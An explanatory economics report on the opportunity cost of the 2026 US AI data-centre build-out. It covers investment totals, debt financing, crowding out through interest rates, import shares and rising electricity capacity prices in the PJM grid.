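# The opportunity cost of AI investment, and how state-directed industrial programmes compare

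## What opportunity cost means, and how large the AI investment is

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best alternative use given up. The term has become a common way to talk about artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of American companies now invest several hundred billion dollars a year in data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. Data centres take electricity, construction workers, computer chips and savings that other people could have used. It is much harder to establish what those people would have done with these resources, and how much that would have been worth, than to establish the size of the spending, which is fairly easy.

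Private companies make most of these choices. Governments have made comparable ones when they set out to create national car industries or invested through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Self-driving cars are another comparison, because investors, most of them private, funded more than a decade of work on them before anyone knew whether it would be profitable.

Suppose a town has $10 million and one building crew free for a year. A clinic would bring residents benefits worth $14 million, a library $12 million and a car park $11 million. If the town builds the library, the opportunity cost is $14 million, the value of the clinic. The car park is not counted because the crew could have built only one thing. The library is worth $2 million more than the town spent on it, but the town is still $2 million worse off than if it had built the clinic.

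People often confuse three kinds of cost, all of which appear in the example. The money spent was $10 million, which became wages for the crew and income for the suppliers, who could all spend it again. The resources used up were the cement, the steel and a year of the crew's work, none of which can be recovered. The value forgone was the clinic. The distinction matters when people say that the money for AI could have paid for hospitals. When Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, the money passes to Nvidia's employees, suppliers and shareholders, who can still put it into hospitals, but the factory time used to make the chips is gone. A hospital loses out if it needed the same electricians or the same loan, and the size of its loss depends on what it would have done with them.

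Opportunity cost also depends on whether resources were scarce. If a second crew had been idle and the town could have borrowed cheaply, it would have built the clinic too, and the library's opportunity cost would have been far less than $14 million. Economists use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened to the same money or resources without the spending. Nobody can observe it, so every estimate of opportunity cost rests on an assumption about it.

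For a whole economy, the assumption usually depends on whether there is full employment, meaning that few workers or machines are idle and extra demand raises prices and interest rates more than output. Near full employment, new spending tends to cause crowding out, a fall in other investment because interest rates rise or inputs become scarcer. A builder of flats who could afford a loan at 5% may cancel the project at 7%. In a slump, new spending can instead cause crowding in, a rise in other investment. Idle workers find jobs and spend their wages, firms get more customers, and some of those firms invest more than they otherwise would have.

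The American economy of 2026 looks much more like the first case. Furman (2026) writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom came when the Federal Reserve already judged the economy to be at full employment and inflation was above the Fed's target. The IMF (2026) described an expansion in which AI-intensive sectors grew much faster than construction, manufacturing and industries sensitive to interest rates. Crowding out would produce this pattern, although tariffs could also have held back some of the same industries.

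The private return on an investment is the gain to those who made it, while the social return is the net gain to everyone, including customers, rivals and people harmed. A company that develops a new AI model collects subscriptions, but its customers may get more out of the model than they pay, rivals may learn from its methods without paying, and neighbours of its data centre may face higher electricity bills. The opportunity cost for a shareholder is the return on the next best investment, and for society it is the next best use of the chips, power and labour, so a project can be worthwhile for one but not the other.

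### The size of the build-out

Most published totals start from capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and power equipment. The largest builders of data centres, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers, and they tell investors each quarter how much they expect to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the October 2026 forecasts of the four biggest. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In January the same four had forecast a little over $640 billion. Their third-quarter spending alone exceeded $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier, after years of growth. Fitzgerald estimates that the four have spent just over $2 trillion on capital projects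 in their entire history, and he thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

Furman uses national statistics to estimate the size of the investment. Spending on American data centres and their computers and communications equipment runs at about 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly $840 billion a year. Part of that would have happened anyway, since companies bought servers long before the current boom. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, or about $440 billion a year. This smaller number is the better starting point for estimating opportunity cost because it rests on a counterfactual, though a crude one that assumes the old trend would have continued.

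The largest figure in circulation is a projection that the United States will invest about $10.3 trillion in AI data centres, their power supply and their equipment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. It comes from *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a professor of finance and real estate at Columbia Business School, wrote for a Brookings Institution conference in September. He bases the projection on electrical capacity, and expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity by 2032. About 57 GW exists now, according to Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, the new capacity would cost $7.5 trillion. Most of the remainder comes from his assumption that the cost per gigawatt will rise by 4% a year, and from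 early work on another 118 GW due after 2032.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that 227 GW, about 43% of all the capacity in the model, is never finished, so the estimate does not assume that developers will complete everything they plan. The result also does not depend much on how fast the economy grows, which Van Nieuwerburgh discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), a podcast interview that 许 published in Chinese in *史上最大投资潮* ("The largest investment boom in history"). The share falls to about 3.5% of GDP with nominal growth of 5% a year, and only to about 3% with real growth of 4% a year, which would be extraordinary for the United States. The result is more sensitive to the 183 GW assumption. If demand for AI disappoints or the power does not arrive, companies will build less and the share will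 be smaller.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares his projection with five earlier American booms. He made most of these comparisons in a March 2026 draft, but with different results.

| Boom | Share of US GDP per year, September 2026 | Share in the March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres, 2025–2032 (projection) | 3.63% | 2.8% |
| Railways | 2.24% | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1.1% | 0.8% |
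| Canals | 0.66% | none given |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% |

In six months the estimate for electrification fell by more than half and the one for highways by almost a third. The historical shares are rough, as Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings. He said the figures are calculated on different bases, the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, and railway investment passed 4% of GDP in some single years. AI ranks first and railways second in both drafts, so the order of the top two seems fairly safe as long as the projection holds. The exact ratio between them is unreliable, since it was 1.6 to 1 in the September draft and 1.2 to 1 in the March draft.

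In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged that the rise in AI investment was not especially large by historical standards (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). They measured spending on American data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, similar to the US shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com years. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were more than five times as large as the AI boom relative to GDP. AI spending has since risen well above that level, so the comparison with shale is out of date, but even 3.63% of GDP would be smaller than the Japanese and Australian booms. The claim that AI investment is "larger than the railways" applies only to American infrastructure.

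### Why the totals differ

These numbers differ mostly because the estimators counted different things.

One reason is that the four companies' guidance covers their spending worldwide, whereas Furman and Van Nieuwerburgh count investment in the United States by anyone. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reported an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that AI spending will total $800 billion worldwide in 2026, with more than 80% of it in the United States. That would put the US share at more than $640 billion, or close to 2% of US GDP.

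Company totals also include much that has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, about $51 billion went to AWS, its cloud computing division, which also serves many ordinary websites and databases. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimated the AI part by adding up data centre construction, networking equipment and above-trend spending on computers. The result was about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, compared with an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

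Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that investment in data centre structures roughly quadrupled from 2021 to 2025. By the fall of 2025, developers had also announced plans for future data centres totalling more than $1 trillion. These plans have an opportunity cost close to nil until work starts or a developer reserves power that somebody else wanted.

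| Figure | Source | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald | All capital expenditure of four companies, worldwide | Guidance for 2026 |
| 2.5% of US GDP ($840 billion a year) | Furman | Data centres, computers and communications equipment in the US, all buyers | Actual, 2026 |
| 1.3% of US GDP | Furman | The same, above the 2015–2022 trend | Actual, third quarter of 2026 |
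| 0.8% of US GDP | Juniewicz | AI-related computing infrastructure in the US | Actual, first quarter of 2026 |
| 1% of US GDP | Aldasoro and colleagues | Data centres and chip factories in the US | Actual, mid-2025 |
| 3.63% of US GDP ($10.3 trillion in all) | Van Nieuwerburgh | AI data centres, power supply and equipment in the US | Projection, average of 2025–2032 |

### What the money buys

Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation starts from a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts, a fifth of a gigawatt, and costs about $8.2 billion. The building costs $2.2 billion, and the extra power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections, costs $0.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion, a little over two-thirds of the total, pays for IT equipment, mainly racks of specialised chips, along with networking and storage. Multiplying the total by five gives the $41 billion per gigawatt.

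The campus holds about 1,170 racks, each drawing around 142 kilowatts. Racks in older data centres drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, so many existing buildings cannot take the new machines without extensive refitting. The site uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

Other evidence also puts the equipment share near two-thirds. Google told investors in October that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure during the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb of three-quarters. The split affects the opportunity cost in two ways. Chips and servers come largely from abroad, so most of the money places no direct demand on American workers, while constructing buildings and substations takes local electricians and grid connections that other projects could use. The equipment also wears out or becomes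 outdated quickly. Google gives its servers a useful life of six years and its data centres seven to forty.

### From cash flow to debt

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all of this out of what their businesses earned. The five largest had capital expenditure of about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. At Fitzgerald's four companies, free cash flow (the money left over after capital expenditure) had already fallen to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

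In economists' standard account, known as the pecking order, a firm first spends its own cash, the cheapest source of funding, and seeks outside funding only when that cash runs out. Each further dollar then costs more. According to the Econbrowser blog post *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026), the hyperscalers reached that point in 2026. Firms could issue new shares instead of borrowing, but Aldasoro and colleagues argue that this suits AI investment poorly because AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which a data centre earns money.

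Spending from cash has an opportunity cost because shareholders could have received the money as dividends and invested it elsewhere. Borrowing changes who stands to lose and how other investment is displaced, since an AI company that issues bonds competes for the same savings as a housebuilder or a utility.

Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers outside the banks and the bond market, is hard to observe and has grown especially fast. Aldasoro and colleagues put such loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, up from almost nothing, and expect $300–600 billion by 2030. The funds charged AI companies almost the same margin as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), which suggests they saw AI as an average risk, while share prices implied spectacular profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that lenders may be underestimating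 the danger or shareholders overestimating the rewards. Both prices could be right, since a lender gets none of the upside and cares only about default, but neither allows much for AI companies doing worse than expected.

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how far such arrangements can go. Meta was the sole owner at first, then sold 80% of the equity, as Van Nieuwerburgh describes in the March draft. The separate company that now holds the project borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, according to the interview that 许 published. (For a site of about 2 GW, that is about $15 billion per gigawatt, far below $41 billion and close to the cost of the buildings and power alone.) Meta rents the site under five successive four-year leases. When each lease ends, Meta must either renew or pay a guarantee that protects the lenders. Accounting rules require a company to record such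 an obligation only if it is at least 70% likely to fall due. Neither the renewal nor the guarantee payment is that likely, so neither appears on Meta's balance sheet, even though one or the other is certain to fall due. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

With debt at 90% of assets, a 10% fall in the project's cash flow could wipe out the owners' stake, and a larger fall would cause losses for the lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count is about $1.4 trillion of debt in structures like this one, roughly half of it owed to banks. He does not call the boom a bubble, and he thinks it is too early to speak of a danger to the whole financial system. But he calculates that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn the return investors expect. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent developers,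 currently take in around $100 billion a year between them, and their revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach that level.

### Five questions for any programme

Size alone does not settle whether a programme was worth its opportunity cost. A small one can waste everything it touches, and a very large one can pay for itself many times over. Five questions help to compare cases as different as a Meta data centre and a state car factory:

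1. What did it displace? The answer needs a counterfactual, and it differs between an economy at full employment and one in a slump.
2. Who bears the loss if it fails? It may fall on shareholders who chose the risk, or on bank depositors, pension savers, taxpayers and customers who did not.
3. What stops it when it fails? Lenders can refuse to renew a loan and shareholders can sell. A ministry can go on paying for decades, and so, for a while, can a company with very large profits from something else.
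4. Who else gains? Suppliers learn, workers take their skills to other employers, and customers may get more than they pay for. This is the part of the social return that the investors' accounts leave out.
5. What remains afterwards? Railway lines and optical fibre outlasted the booms that paid for them. A data centre leaves a building and a grid connection that may serve for decades, around equipment with a life of about six years.

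## How AI investment raises interest rates and what it displaces

Economists usually make the crowding-out argument about government deficits in an economy near full employment. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, applies it to AI companies and concludes that their spending is crowding out investment in everything else. Two months earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs studied the same boom and found an effect on borrowing costs that most companies would hardly notice.

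### From data centres to mortgages

AI investment raises interest rates partly through the bond market. AI companies sell bonds to pay for construction, and savers who buy them have less to lend to anyone else, so other borrowers must offer a higher return. In *Who Dropped the Bonds?*, Krugman (2026) notes that the rate on a standard 30-year American mortgage rose from about 6% just before the Iran war to almost 7.3% by the start of October 2026, which adds $431 a month to the payments on a $500,000 loan. He thinks AI companies' demand for funds is probably the biggest cause, with the war as a trigger and some forced selling by indebted investors adding to the rise. A week earlier, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), he had admitted to some doubts about what was happening.

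The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, also raises rates when inflation runs above its 2% target, and AI contributes to that inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that data centres had driven up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, that software prices had also risen, and that together these increases had raised the overall inflation rate. The Fed raised its policy rate in September and left it at 3.75–4% in October. *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that almost all the officials at the October meeting thought further rises would probably be appropriate. Many mentioned AI demand, but the "vast majority" mentioned energy prices, so AI was only part of the reason.

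An investment boom also tends to raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, as Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explains. If the neutral rate rises by half a percentage point, a policy rate of 4% restrains the economy less than it did before, and the Fed has to set a higher rate to get the same effect.

Rising share prices add to the upward pressure on interest rates. In an interview reported in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect* (Ma, 2025), Neil Dutta, head of economic research at Renaissance Macro Research, said that investors reward companies for announcing more AI spending, which lifts the stock market and may lead the Fed to keep policy tighter than it otherwise would. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates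 that households spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. After the gains since late 2022, this extra spending comes to between 0.5% and 1% of GDP a year.

Higher rates then make long-term borrowing more expensive. Families put off buying houses, so developers start fewer of them, and companies cancel factories and offices whose income would no longer cover the loan payments.

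### Why AI spending barely reacts

AI companies face higher rates too, but the rates matter less to them because chips lose their value quickly. Suppose one firm borrows $1 million for servers and repays it in equal annual payments over six years, roughly the life of the machines, while another borrows $1 million for a warehouse and repays it the same way over forty. The same rise in interest rates would increase the warehouse firm's annual payments by a larger percentage.

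| | Servers, 6 years | Warehouse, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment at 5% interest | $197,000 | $58,300 |
| Annual payment at 7% interest | $210,000 | $75,000 |
| Increase | 6.5% | 29% |

The first firm must recover the price of its servers before they wear out, so that price makes up most of its annual payment and interest adds little. The second firm spreads the price of its warehouse over so many years that interest makes up most of its payment. The same two-point rise in interest rates therefore increases the second firm's annual payment by more than four times as much in percentage terms.

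AI companies also expect returns far larger than the interest they pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) gives the example of a modern rack with 72 AI chips. The rack costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and around $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies quoted rents of $6.6–10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, so one in constant use would pay for itself in about a year. Two extra percentage points of interest on $4.5 million would add $90,000 a year, roughly 1% of the rent. The calculation assumes full use at list prices, which large customers negotiate down, but even at half the rent the interest would be a minor cost.

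Companies behaved in 2026 much as this arithmetic predicts. *Juros mais altos nos EUA não freiam boom da IA* (Smith and Casselman, 2026), a New York Times article published in Portuguese, reported that higher borrowing costs were squeezing households and firms but doing little to restrain AI investment. Two weeks later, *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* (Hoffman, 2026) found that the largest AI companies were still borrowing as rates rose.

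The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, disagrees in part. He said in October that AI spending is not immune to higher borrowing costs, and by then investors had become more selective about which projects to finance (Estrada, 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*). His warning seems most likely to apply to the firms that own data centres and rent them to the hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh lists developers, infrastructure funds and private equity investors among them. These firms often borrow most of the cost, and they may own the long-lived building rather than the chips.

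If AI companies do not cut back when interest rates rise, others have to cut back more. Ajay Rajadhyaksha, chairman of global research at Barclays, made this point in remarks carried by 金融界's *美联储最怕的事发生了* (2026) ("What the Fed fears most has happened"). Higher rates normally slow housing first and then the rest of the economy. When a large and fast-growing part of the economy does not respond to rates, the Fed has to slow the rate-sensitive parts more to bring inflation down. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients in November that offsetting AI demand and oil prices would take "near-recessionary conditions" in those parts, Lichtenberg reports. They include people with mortgages and car loans, and small firms that borrow to meet payroll.

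### Investment, saving and borrowing from abroad

A piece of national accounting limits where the resources for a boom can come from:

**investment = domestic saving + net borrowing from abroad**

Everything a country produces goes to consumption (by households or the government), investment, or exports, and imports add to what is available. Saving is the part of the country's income that households and the government do not consume. A country that invests more than it saves must therefore import more than it exports, and it can pay for the difference only by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. This accounting leaves out some smaller items, such as income from investments abroad.

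An extra dollar of AI investment therefore requires a dollar less of other investment, a dollar more of saving, or a dollar more of borrowing from abroad. In a slump, saving rises almost automatically, because unemployed people find work and save part of their new income. Near full employment, saving can rise much less in this way.

In the United States, investment in data centres and their equipment is now 1.3% of GDP above its old trend. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026, according to Furman. That 0.7-point drop is about half the size of the increase in AI investment, so total private investment rose only a little. McKay described the total as roughly flat since 2018. He told Horwich that if AI is such a great opportunity, one would expect the country to invest more, "but we have not done that in the aggregate."

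The other half had to come from domestic saving or from abroad. The trade balance has hardly moved, so extra foreign borrowing is an unlikely source. Households are also an unlikely source, because the personal saving rate is near a historic low. The federal government is borrowing rather than saving. That leaves companies, and the hyperscalers did pay for most of the early boom out of their own profits.

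The identity does not show why other investment fell. AI companies may have displaced it, or it may have fallen for unrelated reasons and freed resources for them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the boom.

### Investment shares now and in the 1990s

Krugman uses the simplest method, plotting the change since the beginning of 2023 in two shares of GDP: business investment in information processing equipment and software, and all other business investment. The first has risen and the second has fallen, which he interprets as dramatic crowding out. A chart by the financier Steve Rattner shows the same split within construction, with data centre construction rising while construction of housing, offices and factories falls.

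Krugman repeated the calculation for the 1990s tech boom to check whether any big new technology would produce this pattern, and found that non-tech investment rose alongside tech investment. He attributes most of the difference to foreigners, who invested so heavily in the United States in the 1990s that they in effect financed the boom. He sees no similar surge of foreign investment in the balance of payments today.

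Public finances were also healthier in the late 1990s. The federal government ran a surplus and bought back some of its bonds, according to Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math*, so it was adding to national saving while companies were investing. The deficit is now close to 6% of GDP, or about $1.8 trillion a year, and the Treasury competes with companies building data centres for the same savings. Both differences fit the identity, because each meant that the technology boom of the 1990s could use more savings without taking them from other borrowers.

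Even then, smaller manufacturers struggled to raise capital as investors poured money into internet companies, according to *The A.I. Boom Is Masking Trump's Policy Blunders*, a New York Times opinion article. This is compatible with Krugman's chart, since total non-tech investment can grow while particular firms struggle to raise money.

The method's weakness is that it has no counterfactual. Krugman compares 2026 with 2023, so his result includes the effects of everything else that changed investment in those years. His comparison with the 1990s shows that a tech boom need not displace other investment, but it does not prove that the AI boom did.

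### The effect on companies' borrowing costs

Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs looked instead at specific ways AI could displace other spending. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* summarises their results, published in August 2026. AI companies, and firms that buy AI services, may cut their other technology budgets, which shifts spending without much effect on GDP. Data centres also draw builders away from other projects, because gross margins on building them are more than twice those on non-tech work.

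The summary quantifies lost investment only for borrowing costs. AI companies have issued so much debt that other companies now pay more to borrow, but Goldman estimates that the increase is just 0.05 percentage points and may have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion. Rindels and Mericle conclude that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and its damage to the rest of the economy.

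These two numbers imply that each percentage-point rise in corporate borrowing costs would reduce other investment by about $200 billion, which is a large response. Goldman's total is small because the estimated rise in rates is small. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the increase in rates one attributes to AI.

### A simulation of the whole economy

Furman tried to estimate how the economy would have performed without the AI boom, using FRB/US, a model that Fed staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, and about 60 of them are estimated from decades of data. He ran the model with and without the above-trend data-centre investment that began in mid-2024. In the simulation, the Fed adjusts its rate gradually as inflation and output change, and the higher rates hold back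 housing and other sectors sensitive to interest rates. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the exercise to anyone who wants a more "general equilibrium" view, in which spending, prices and interest rates all affect each other.

In Furman's FRB/US simulations, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. With the rise in share prices included, GDP rose by 0.6% and unemployment fell by 0.3 points. If data centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the share it should reach by the end of 2026, the effect of that spending alone on GDP would grow to about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect would be about 0.7%. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman stresses that FRB/US is just one model.

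The effect on GDP is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Furman assumes an import share of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction, or 75% overall. The extra spending was worth 1.3% of GDP, so about 1 percentage point went to foreign producers and only about 0.3 points became demand for American production. Trade data suggest that the import share could be even higher, which would make the effect on GDP smaller.

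Earlier claims about AI and growth often ignored imports and the activity that AI investment displaced. Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. He warned at the time that the economy would still have grown without them, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that tech investment contributed about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 percentage points off an annualised growth rate of 2.1%, according to figures from Fed economists reported by the Turkish outlet Harici.

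Such estimates remain uncertain. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to choose which categories to include and how to treat imports. The paper's own measure of AI's net contribution varies widely from one quarter to the next.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 0.7-point fall in non-AI private investment equals about $235 billion a year, more than twenty times Goldman Sachs's figure of $10 billion. The size of the boom does not explain the gap, because Goldman puts American AI investment in 2026 at just under $600 billion, between Furman's $840 billion for all such equipment and his $440 billion for the part above trend.

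Some of the gap comes from what the $10 billion covers. It includes only companies that pay more for credit because AI firms have issued so much debt. It excludes families who cannot afford a mortgage and projects that lost their builders to a data centre. It also seems to exclude any changes the Fed makes to interest rates in response to AI.

The rest depends on why rates rose. By Goldman's ratio of $200 billion per percentage point, it would take a rise of about 1.2 points to reduce other investment by $235 billion. Mortgage rates rose by about 1.3 points between the start of the Iran war and October 2026, so if AI caused most of that rise, as Krugman suspects, the two estimates would be much closer than they look. (Mortgages and company loans respond somewhat differently, so this is only a rough comparison.)

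However, the timing does not fit. Rates rose most steeply in September 2026, after Goldman's note and too late to stop much of the construction in Furman's figures. Carpinelli and colleagues show that investment in housing and other buildings was already declining in the first three quarters of 2025. The rate rises of autumn 2026 cannot have caused that decline, and most of their effect on building is probably still to come.

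Several other things were holding investment down. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2026 that tariffs had cut business investment growth by about 1.5 percentage points in 2025 and would cut it by another 0.7 in 2026. McKay puts total private investment, including housing, at about $5.5 trillion, so a combined loss of 2.2% would be at most around $120 billion. Tariffs alone could therefore account for up to half of the $235 billion.

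Furman finds that over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on factory construction fell by 22%. Office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%, as did total nonresidential construction excluding data centres and power. The extra drop in factories looks like the end of the 2023–24 boom, when the CHIPS Act subsidised semiconductor plants and the Inflation Reduction Act subsidised clean energy manufacturing. Any comparison with those years starts near a peak. Goldman had expected the drag from the end of that boom to fade in 2026, though, so something else may have made the drop worse. The main exception was power construction, which includes oil and gas. It rose by 6%, and some of that probably serves data centres.

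Offices and warehouses are a better test, since the subsidies did not inflate them. Remote work has hurt offices but not warehouses, which fell just as far. High interest rates are a plausible common cause, but the Fed's long fight against inflation accounts for much of their level, as Horwich notes, and energy prices and public borrowing also contributed.

Horwich's account also suggests that causation ran partly from housing to AI. High rates had already weakened housing, which left savings and workers for data centres to use, and this is one reason the AI boom has not pushed rates up further. If so, AI has displaced less than the raw fall suggests. But it would still have an opportunity cost, because without the boom rates would probably have come down and housebuilding might have recovered. Comparing 2026 with 2023 does not capture that missed recovery.

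As another rough check, Furman's import share implies that a quarter of the $440 billion of above-trend spending, or $110 billion a year, went on American labour and products. The buildout itself cannot have taken much more than that away from other domestic uses. In his simulation GDP rose by nearly as much, so a good part of that work was extra output rather than work diverted from other uses. Spending by shareholders who have become richer would add to the pressure on domestic resources.

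Together, the figures suggest that AI has so far displaced tens of billions of dollars a year of other American investment. That is several times Goldman's estimate, but well under half of the fall in investment that Krugman's method would attribute to AI. The range is wide because nobody has separated the effects of AI, tariffs and the fight against inflation on interest rates. It will probably move up if interest rates stay at their late-2026 levels.

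### Imports postpone the cost

Imported equipment doesn't use American factories or workers, which is why Furman finds so little effect on domestic output. But the country still has to pay for it. Suppose a company imports $100 billion of servers and foreigners lend the money at 5%. No American housebuilder loses workers, and the Fed sees little extra demand at home. The United States now sends $5 billion a year abroad in interest, however, and to repay the loan it must one day export $100 billion more than it imports, so Americans will have to make goods for foreigners to use.

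If the debt is repaid slowly, the servers will need replacing long before it is paid off, and several times within the term of an ordinary mortgage. Carpinelli and colleagues expect this permanent need for replacements to keep reducing companies' free cash flow. The country comes out ahead if the servers earn more than the interest and the cost of replacing them. Otherwise, it still owes the debt but lacks the income to cover it.

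The import figures slightly overstate how much money leaves the country. Most of the servers come from countries such as Mexico and Vietnam, but Nvidia, an American company, often designs the most expensive chips inside them and earns a large profit on each one. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not fully record this income as American.

So far the United States does not seem to have borrowed much more from abroad than before. Furman finds that the part of the trade deficit due to AI has surged, but the rest has shrunk enough to leave the total roughly unchanged. Americans have in effect already paid for many of the servers by importing fewer other goods or exporting more, and tariffs probably explain some of that shift. Without the AI imports, though, the deficit would probably have shrunk and the country would owe foreigners less than it does, so by that comparison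 Americans have put off a good deal of the cost.

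## Competition for electricity, builders, chips and researchers

Higher interest rates affect every borrower. AI companies also crowd out other buyers more directly, by outbidding them for things the economy cannot quickly produce more of. How much those buyers lose depends largely on how fast supply grows.

Suppose factories make 100 large transformers a year and sell them all to electricity utilities for $1 million each. Data centre developers then order 20 and will pay almost any price. Assume utilities buy 0.5% fewer transformers for every 1% rise in the price. If the factories cannot raise output, the price must rise by 40% before the utilities give up the 20 that the developers want. If the factories make 1.5% more for every 1% rise in the price, a 10% rise is enough to supply the developers.

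| | Before | Slow supply | Fast supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1 million | $1.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Transformers made | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Bought by developers | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bought by utilities | 100 | 80 | 95 |

The utilities lose 20 transformers if supply is slow and 5 if it is fast. When supply is slow, they also pay the manufacturers an extra $32 million for the 80 they still buy, but only the 20 missing transformers count towards the opportunity cost. The 15 extra transformers in the last column also have an opportunity cost, because their steel and labour could have gone into something else.

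### Electricity

Data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2026). Virginia belongs to PJM, the grid operator that runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 states and the District of Columbia.

PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and buys that much capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for this capacity and recover the cost from their customers. A forecast of new data centres can therefore raise household bills before the centres are built.

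Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, give the price in each recent auction, in dollars per megawatt per day:

| Year of delivery | Auction price |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

Price caps kept the last three from going higher. In New Jersey, where limited transmission had already made capacity more expensive, the price rose from $53.31 in 2024/25 to $333.69 in 2027/28. For a household that needs 3 kilowatts at the peak, the annual cost rises from about $58 to $365, an increase of roughly $26 a month, before counting its share of the reserve.

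PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated the data centres' share by comparing the auction results with and without the large new loads. In the 2026/27 auction, those loads raised the total cost by 82% and the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. These results are close to the slow-supply column above. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, 46% of the total. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion he attributed to them in the December 2025 auction was for data centres that did not exist yet.

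Most of the $29.4 billion is a transfer from customers, including households, to the owners of existing power plants. The figure therefore greatly overstates the resources that data centres have taken from other uses, though households still face higher bills. The physical loss so far is a smaller reserve. The two latest auctions fell 5.6 percentage points short of the 20% reserve target, which makes blackouts more likely in extreme weather.

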